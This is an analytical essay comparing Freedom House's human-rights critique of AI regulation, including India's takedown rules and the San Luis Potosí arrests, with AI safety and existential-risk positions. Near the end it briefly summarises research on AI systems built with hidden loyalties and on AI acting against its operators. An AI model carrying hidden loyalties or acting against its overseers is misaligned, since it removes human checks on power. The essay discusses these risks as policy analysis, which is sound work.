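By 2026 Freedom House was documenting AI rules that governments could use, or had used, against legitimate speech. India's February 2026 rules require prominent labels on AI-generated content, which Freedom House had long asked for. They also require anything the authorities flag to be removed within three hours, whether or not AI produced it, a deadline Freedom House opposes.

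*India's tougher AI social media rules spark censorship fears* (Bukhari, 2026) reports that the rules were due to take effect on the last day of an international AI summit in New Delhi. According to News Arena India, Rob Sherman, a policy executive at Meta, said there that the company investigates each government request itself and often cannot finish in three hours. Meta would benefit from a longer deadline, but its claim is plausible, because someone has to understand the post, often in a regional language, and get legal advice before refusing an order.

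In November 2025 the Mexican state of San Luis Potosí added offences to its penal code for using AI to imitate a person's image or voice without consent and for deliberately spreading AI-generated disinformation. One of the offences carried one to three years in prison, according to *Congreso de San Luis Potosí deroga la Ley Serrano* (Estrada, 2026). The arrests that followed were reportedly connected with a video in which a local criminal gang accused the governor, Ricardo Gallardo, of corruption, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' statement *Journalists in Mexican state of San Luis Potosí jailed* (2026). Gallardo said the video was AI-generated.

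On May 21, 2026, police arrested Eréndira Reyes and her daughter Alejandra Hermosillo, the two online journalists whose case Vesteinsson describes. Entre Líneas' *Encarcela SLP a periodistas por hacer contenido en IA* (2026) reports a third detainee, who ran a page about local crime, and warrants for ten more people. Most had shared the material rather than made it. The accusations also concerned a picture of the governor's wife, a senator, with a politician from another state. The law's exception for journalism did not prevent the arrests. Such a law gives officials a strong reason to call any damaging video artificial, because people who share it can then be jailed.

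### Would the tests have exposed these laws?

The San Luis Potosí law fails at least two of the tests on information available at the time. *"Ley Serrano", un arma vs. periodistas* (Pulso Diario San Luis, 2026) reports that legislators did not consult reporters. Mexico's national human rights commission warned on November 15, 2025, three days before the state published the law, that penalising "disinformation" in vague terms could inhibit public debate (CNDH, 2025). Independent oversight is harder to judge in advance, because the abuse came from how prosecutors used the law. The exception for journalists might have reassured someone who read only the text.

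India's rules show that the tests have to be applied clause by clause. The labelling requirement could pass on its own. The three-hour deadline fails on human rights standards, because it encourages platforms to remove lawful posts, and on oversight, because an official can issue the order without a court. It also does badly on consultation, because the draft that the government published for comment in October 2025 covered labels but not the new deadline. A single verdict on the whole package could have missed these problems because the labelling requirement is reasonable.

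The tests would probably have identified both problems, but they have no force of their own. Pressure from people and institutions that the governor did not control helped in San Luis Potosí. Press freedom groups publicised the arrests, and the human rights commission had already challenged the law as unconstitutional (CNDH, 2026). In early June the federal interior ministry announced the two women's release (Mercado, 2026, *Segob informa liberación de periodistas de San Luis Potosí*). The state congress repealed the offences on July 30, after protests and at Gallardo's request. Vesteinsson's account stops at the arrests because the coverage period ended in May.

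China and Iran have no equivalent of that commission, and their governments will not let anyone test their laws, so Freedom House has to turn to companies and other countries. It asks companies to challenge abusive orders in court, tell users about them, and keep unavoidable restrictions as brief and local as possible. If a government threatens to ban a service, Freedom House wants the company to sue before complying. That is a lot to ask of a company that could lose a market of a billion people, and a three-hour deadline for removing a post leaves no time to sue first. The company can still keep the post visible abroad and contest the order afterwards.

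Democracies can act without the consent of abusive governments. In 2023 Funk and colleagues asked them to restrict trade with surveillance companies whose government clients target journalists, as the United States had begun to do. *Freedom House Charts 'Seismic Shifts' on the Global Internet* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that at the launch of the 2026 report, Jennifer Brody of Freedom House called for more satellite internet and for funding of tools to get around censorship. These measures can limit the reach of a repressive law without changing it, but they cost money, and the United States, once the main funder of such work, has cut its support. *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) reports that Freedom House can no longer afford local researchers in every country it covers and now relies on summaries written by its own staff,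 with outside experts reviewing only some of them.

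## How the argument compares with safety and existential-risk positions

Funk and colleagues mentioned existential risk only once in the 2023 essay. They wrote that many observers had debated the existential risks of future AI, but that these risks "should not be allowed to overshadow" the damage AI was already doing to internet freedom. This could mean that existential risk is unreal, that it is less urgent than present harms, or that it draws attention away from them.

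Funk and colleagues claim only that concern about extinction could draw attention away from censorship and surveillance. They don't argue that advanced AI is incapable of causing a catastrophe or estimate how likely one is. They call regulation urgent because AI already contributes to repression, but they never rank repression above extinction. Someone who expected AI to kill everybody within 20 years could agree with their claim. It is also a warning rather than a finding, since they name no government that neglected censorship or surveillance because it was worried about extinction.

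*Advances In AI are Compounding Internet Freedom's Decline* (2023), an article by Freedom House staff published the day after the essay, was more specific about who was being ignored. It complained that governments had largely left civil society out of making AI rules. That complaint holds whether or not one believes AI could cause human extinction.

### The statements of 2023

The public argument had begun in March 2023 with the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If they refused, it said, governments should impose a moratorium. The letter's first question was whether to let machines flood information channels with propaganda, though it is best known for its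 warning about nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The institute also asked for watermarks, audits, new regulators and liability for harm that AI causes.

More than 31,000 people have signed. The Future of Life Institute lists Marc Rotenberg among the prominent signatories. He is president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which campaigns for AI rules based on fundamental rights, so the human-rights and safety camps already overlapped.

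The institute's pause letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models, in its first footnote. Within days, the DAIR Institute's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* objected that the harms of AI "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems", and argued that regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. The statement agreed with some of the letter's proposals, including watermarks, but called them "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype", as Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reports.

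Funk and colleagues used the same verb six months later, but the *Stochastic Parrots* statement went further. It called the "powerful digital minds" in the letter imagined, which comes close to saying that the danger is unreal. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the statement, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". She also thought the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters. The Musk Foundation was a major donor.

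On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind modern AI. People who disagreed about how AI might cause extinction, what the evidence was or what to do about it could easily sign the statement because it addressed none of these questions.

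The British government then held the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023. In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the EU warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable general-purpose models. They also said such models might amplify disinformation, and accepted that governments needed to address human rights, privacy and bias. China and Saudi Arabia joined the declaration, which suggests that its mention of human rights committed governments to little.

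Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including Amnesty International and Britain's Trades Union Congress, sent an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. They called the summit a closed event preoccupied with remote existential risks and said it marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. Their examples were people fired by an algorithm, unfairly profiled when applying for a loan, or living under authoritarian biometric surveillance. Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, made much the same point in a speech in London during the summit, when she asked whether a young father's wrongful imprisonment because of biased facial recognition was not existential for his family.

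Free Press' *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns* describes another letter, this one about media coverage. Its signers objected that technology executives and their publicists had defined the risks for too long, while governments "exploit technology to surveil and oppress us". The letter comes closest of all these texts to Freedom House's argument.

Freedom House could not have signed most of these documents. Four researchers wrote the *Stochastic Parrots* reply, only governments and the EU joined the Bletchley Declaration, and individuals signed the pause letter and the extinction statement. None of the prominent signatories listed with the pause letter gave Freedom House as an affiliation. It is unclear whether Freedom House joined the letter to Sunak.

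### What each side would regulate

| Text | Who or what causes the harm | Systems covered | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom House's essay | Governments, and companies that comply with them or cut safeguards | Any AI that affects rights | Binding law, audits, impact assessments, appeals |
| Pause letter | Labs racing to build systems they cannot control | Models more powerful than GPT-4 | Pause, safety protocols, audits, watermarks |
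| *Stochastic Parrots* reply | People and companies deploying automated systems | Systems in use | Transparency, accountability, labour protection |
| Extinction statement | Not specified | Not specified | None |
| Bletchley Declaration | Misuse or loss of control | Mainly the most capable models | Safety testing, shared research, transparency |
| Letter to Sunak | Employers, governments and large technology companies | Systems in use | A say for the people affected |

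The difference in coverage matters most in practice. The Future of Life Institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that a pause would not affect systems already on the market. The automated filters in Vietnam and the software behind Venezuela's fake newsreaders were already on the market, so a pause would have left them running even if every lab had respected it.

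The sides also disagree about who is responsible. In TIME's *Global Internet Freedom Declines, Aided by AI* (2023), Allie Funk said the main drivers of the past decade's decline in internet freedom were democracy's broader retreat and China's success in exporting its model of a state-controlled internet. On that view, AI is a tool, and the people to restrain are those who hold power. The pause letter warned that nobody, including the developers, might be able to predict or control the next systems, in which case restraining the user would not be enough.

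Freedom House and safety researchers also use different kinds of evidence. Freedom House counts documented cases in named countries over twelve months, while safety researchers rely more on theoretical arguments and on tests of what a model could do. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards because, after testing, it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological or chemical weapons. Freedom House would have had no case to record, because nobody had used the model to make a weapon.

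### SB 1047 and the impact assessment

California nearly wrote the safety framing into law in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train, along with some expensive modified versions of them. It targeted "critical harms": mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and comparably grave events.

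Before training such a model, a company would have had to write a safety protocol, protect the model from theft and make sure it could shut the model down completely under SB 1047. Before release, it would have had to test whether the model could cause or enable a critical harm, and the bill would have barred it from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of one. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked the company's compliance every year, and the company would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general.

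A human rights impact assessment of the same model would start with the people it might affect. The assessor might ask Thai journalists what happened when they used it, and learn that it refused to write a pamphlet against their king. The company could then change the training and give users a way to complain. SB 1047 would not have covered that refusal, because it causes no deaths. Nor would the bill have covered a police force's facial recognition cameras, even if the force used them to arrest everyone at a demonstration, because the software costs far too little to train.

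Conversely, an impact assessment's interviews with journalists or other affected groups will not reveal whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. Finding that out requires biologists, confidential tests and access to the model before its safeguards are in place. An assessor could commission this work, but few human rights groups could do it themselves.

The two methods are easier to combine than the public dispute suggests. The United Nations' Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, the usual basis for impact assessments, tell companies that can't address every harm at once to start with the most severe. They define severity by how grave a harm is, how many people it affects and whether it can be remedied. Extinction would be the most severe harm by all three criteria, so an assessor who took a small chance of it seriously would have to include it.

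Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. His main objection was that the bill judged models by their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. Freedom House would have had the same complaint, though Newsom also worried about innovation, and much of the AI industry had lobbied against the bill. OpenAI opposed it 15 months after its chief executive signed the extinction statement. This suggests that a company's warnings about extinction are weak evidence that it wants strict rules, which was one of the suspicions of the *Stochastic Parrots* researchers and the groups that wrote to Sunak.

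### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich, tests the claim that existential risk takes attention from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits, and then said how much various risks worried them.

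The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were already much more concerned about immediate harms than existential ones. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction claim, in which people who hear about extinction stop caring about biased algorithms.

Funk and colleagues were writing mainly about policymakers, however, and the experiments provide little evidence about them. A participant can report being very worried about every risk on the list, while a legislature has limited committee hours and a foundation has a limited budget. Reading a few headlines is also very different from living through a year of summits, hearings and news coverage on the same subject. Ministers might follow that agenda even if voters' concerns stayed the same. A proper test would have to track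 budgets and legislative time.

Governments' actions in 2023 give mixed evidence on whether fear of extinction displaces rights protections. The Bletchley summit prioritized the most capable models, and Britain had already set aside £100 million for a taskforce on them. But President Biden's executive order, signed two days before the summit, required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests and directed agencies to act against algorithmic discrimination. European negotiators added rules for general-purpose models to the AI Act in the same months that they settled its impact assessments, and the Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights. Rights protections later weakened in both the United States and the European Union, but the most easily identified causes are a change of president and pressure to reduce the burden on business, which have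 little to do with fear of extinction.

### Acting before the harm is visible

People who worry about catastrophe have a good answer to the demand for documented harm. An irreversible disaster that can happen only once will have no past cases until it is too late to prevent it. Few people think arms control is a waste of time just because nobody has fought a full-scale nuclear war. Counting countries over the past twelve months is a sensible way to study censorship, but it can't show whether next year's models will be controllable. The risk of extinction could be large even if Freedom House is right about every case in its essay.

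Taken alone, this answer would justify precautions against any disaster someone can imagine. Safety researchers therefore need some independent reason to think the danger is real, such as capability test results or a convincing argument that control will fail. They also have to weigh the downsides of the precautions. The pause letter called for governments to oversee and track the most capable systems and large concentrations of computing power. That may be reasonable in a democracy with independent courts, but cases in India and San Luis Potosí show how officials can turn an AI rule against their critics, and a government that oversees who may train a model could do the same.

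The disagreement is more about facts than values. If AI only makes existing problems worse, the familiar remedies that Funk and colleagues recommend will mostly be enough, and focusing on catastrophe is a distraction. If AI systems become able to act against the wishes of everyone who operates them, those remedies will not address the problem, because they all assume that some person or institution is in control and can be held to account.

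### The shared fear of permanent dictatorship

Writers on existential risk shared Freedom House's concern about authoritarian rule well before 2023. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord counted a totalitarian world from which nobody could escape as an existential catastrophe, even if humanity survived. Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside of the Center for AI Safety developed the point in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), warning that governments could use AI surveillance, censorship and persuasion to make their rule very hard to overthrow. The center, which was behind the extinction statement, was worried about some of the same tools as Freedom House that year.

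*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains how such a regime might begin. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials, who can leak or delay an illegal order. If AI systems can do their work, a small group no longer needs their cooperation. Davidson and colleagues identify three dangers: a leader could deploy AI systems loyal to him personally, someone could build hidden loyalties into systems that others trust, and a few people could get exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities. They include company executives among the potential plotters, along with heads of state and military officers.

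The amplifier argument and the catastrophic one overlap because both describe AI removing checks on power. Freedom House describes AI helping censors and police officers do more, while Davidson and colleagues describe a ruler using AI to replace the police. The facial recognition that made protests in China smaller still depended on officers, some of whom might one day have changed sides. Replacing them would remove that check, much as hidden censorship removes the check that public anger provides.

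The remedies also overlap. Davidson and colleagues want developers to forbid their models from assisting coups, auditors to search models for hidden loyalties, and several independent institutions to have access to the strongest capabilities so that no single office controls them. Freedom House asked in 2023 for independent audits, protection from "unsafe systems" and openness about how companies design and test AI. The pause letter also called for outside audits. One auditor might check whether a removal system deletes lawful posts in Vietnamese, and another whether a military model obeys secret instructions. But both need a legal right to examine systems that companies would rather keep private, and human-rights and safety groups could campaign for that right together.

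In 2023, some people were already calling for attention to both present harms and future risks. Alondra Nelson had helped lead the White House office that wrote the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, whose protections Freedom House wanted in the executive order. In VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*, she cites a working group's view that present harms and uncertain future risks both "warrant urgent attention". In October 2023, the Future of Life Institute joined Encode Justice, a youth campaign group, in a letter proposing three US policies to address current and future harms together.

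### The dispute in 2026

The safety side has made progress since Newsom vetoed SB 1047. In September 2025 he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, but omits the earlier bill's compulsory audits. More than 134,000 people have signed the Future of Life Institute's 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Buza and Yönt Gökcen (2026) report in *Global Digital Policy Roundup* that 20 governments and the EU adopted *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* in September 2026.

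The institute's language has also moved closer to Freedom House's. Its *Pro-Human AI Declaration* of March 2026 warned of power concentrating in unaccountable institutions and called for AI that protects dignity and liberty.

Freedom House no longer argues with the existential-risk camp in its main report. Vesteinsson's 2026 essay does not repeat the warning that fear of extinction would overshadow other AI harms. He writes that much of the AI policy conversation has centred on comprehensive frameworks and "safety concerns", while recent laws have dealt with narrower problems such as impersonation and harassment. Those laws fit poorly with that warning because they address present harms, though he complains that some governments legislated badly.

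He also pays more attention to what AI may become. He says agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision, is already transforming the internet, and he wants free expression and open exchange to guide how societies adapt. Hendrix and Jahangir report that Freedom House wants policymakers to put internet freedom at the centre of decisions about these systems. Safety researchers worry about the same agents because they act without anyone checking each step. Freedom House has so far offered few details beyond this principle. For instance, it has not said what an agent should do when a government orders it to report what its user reads.
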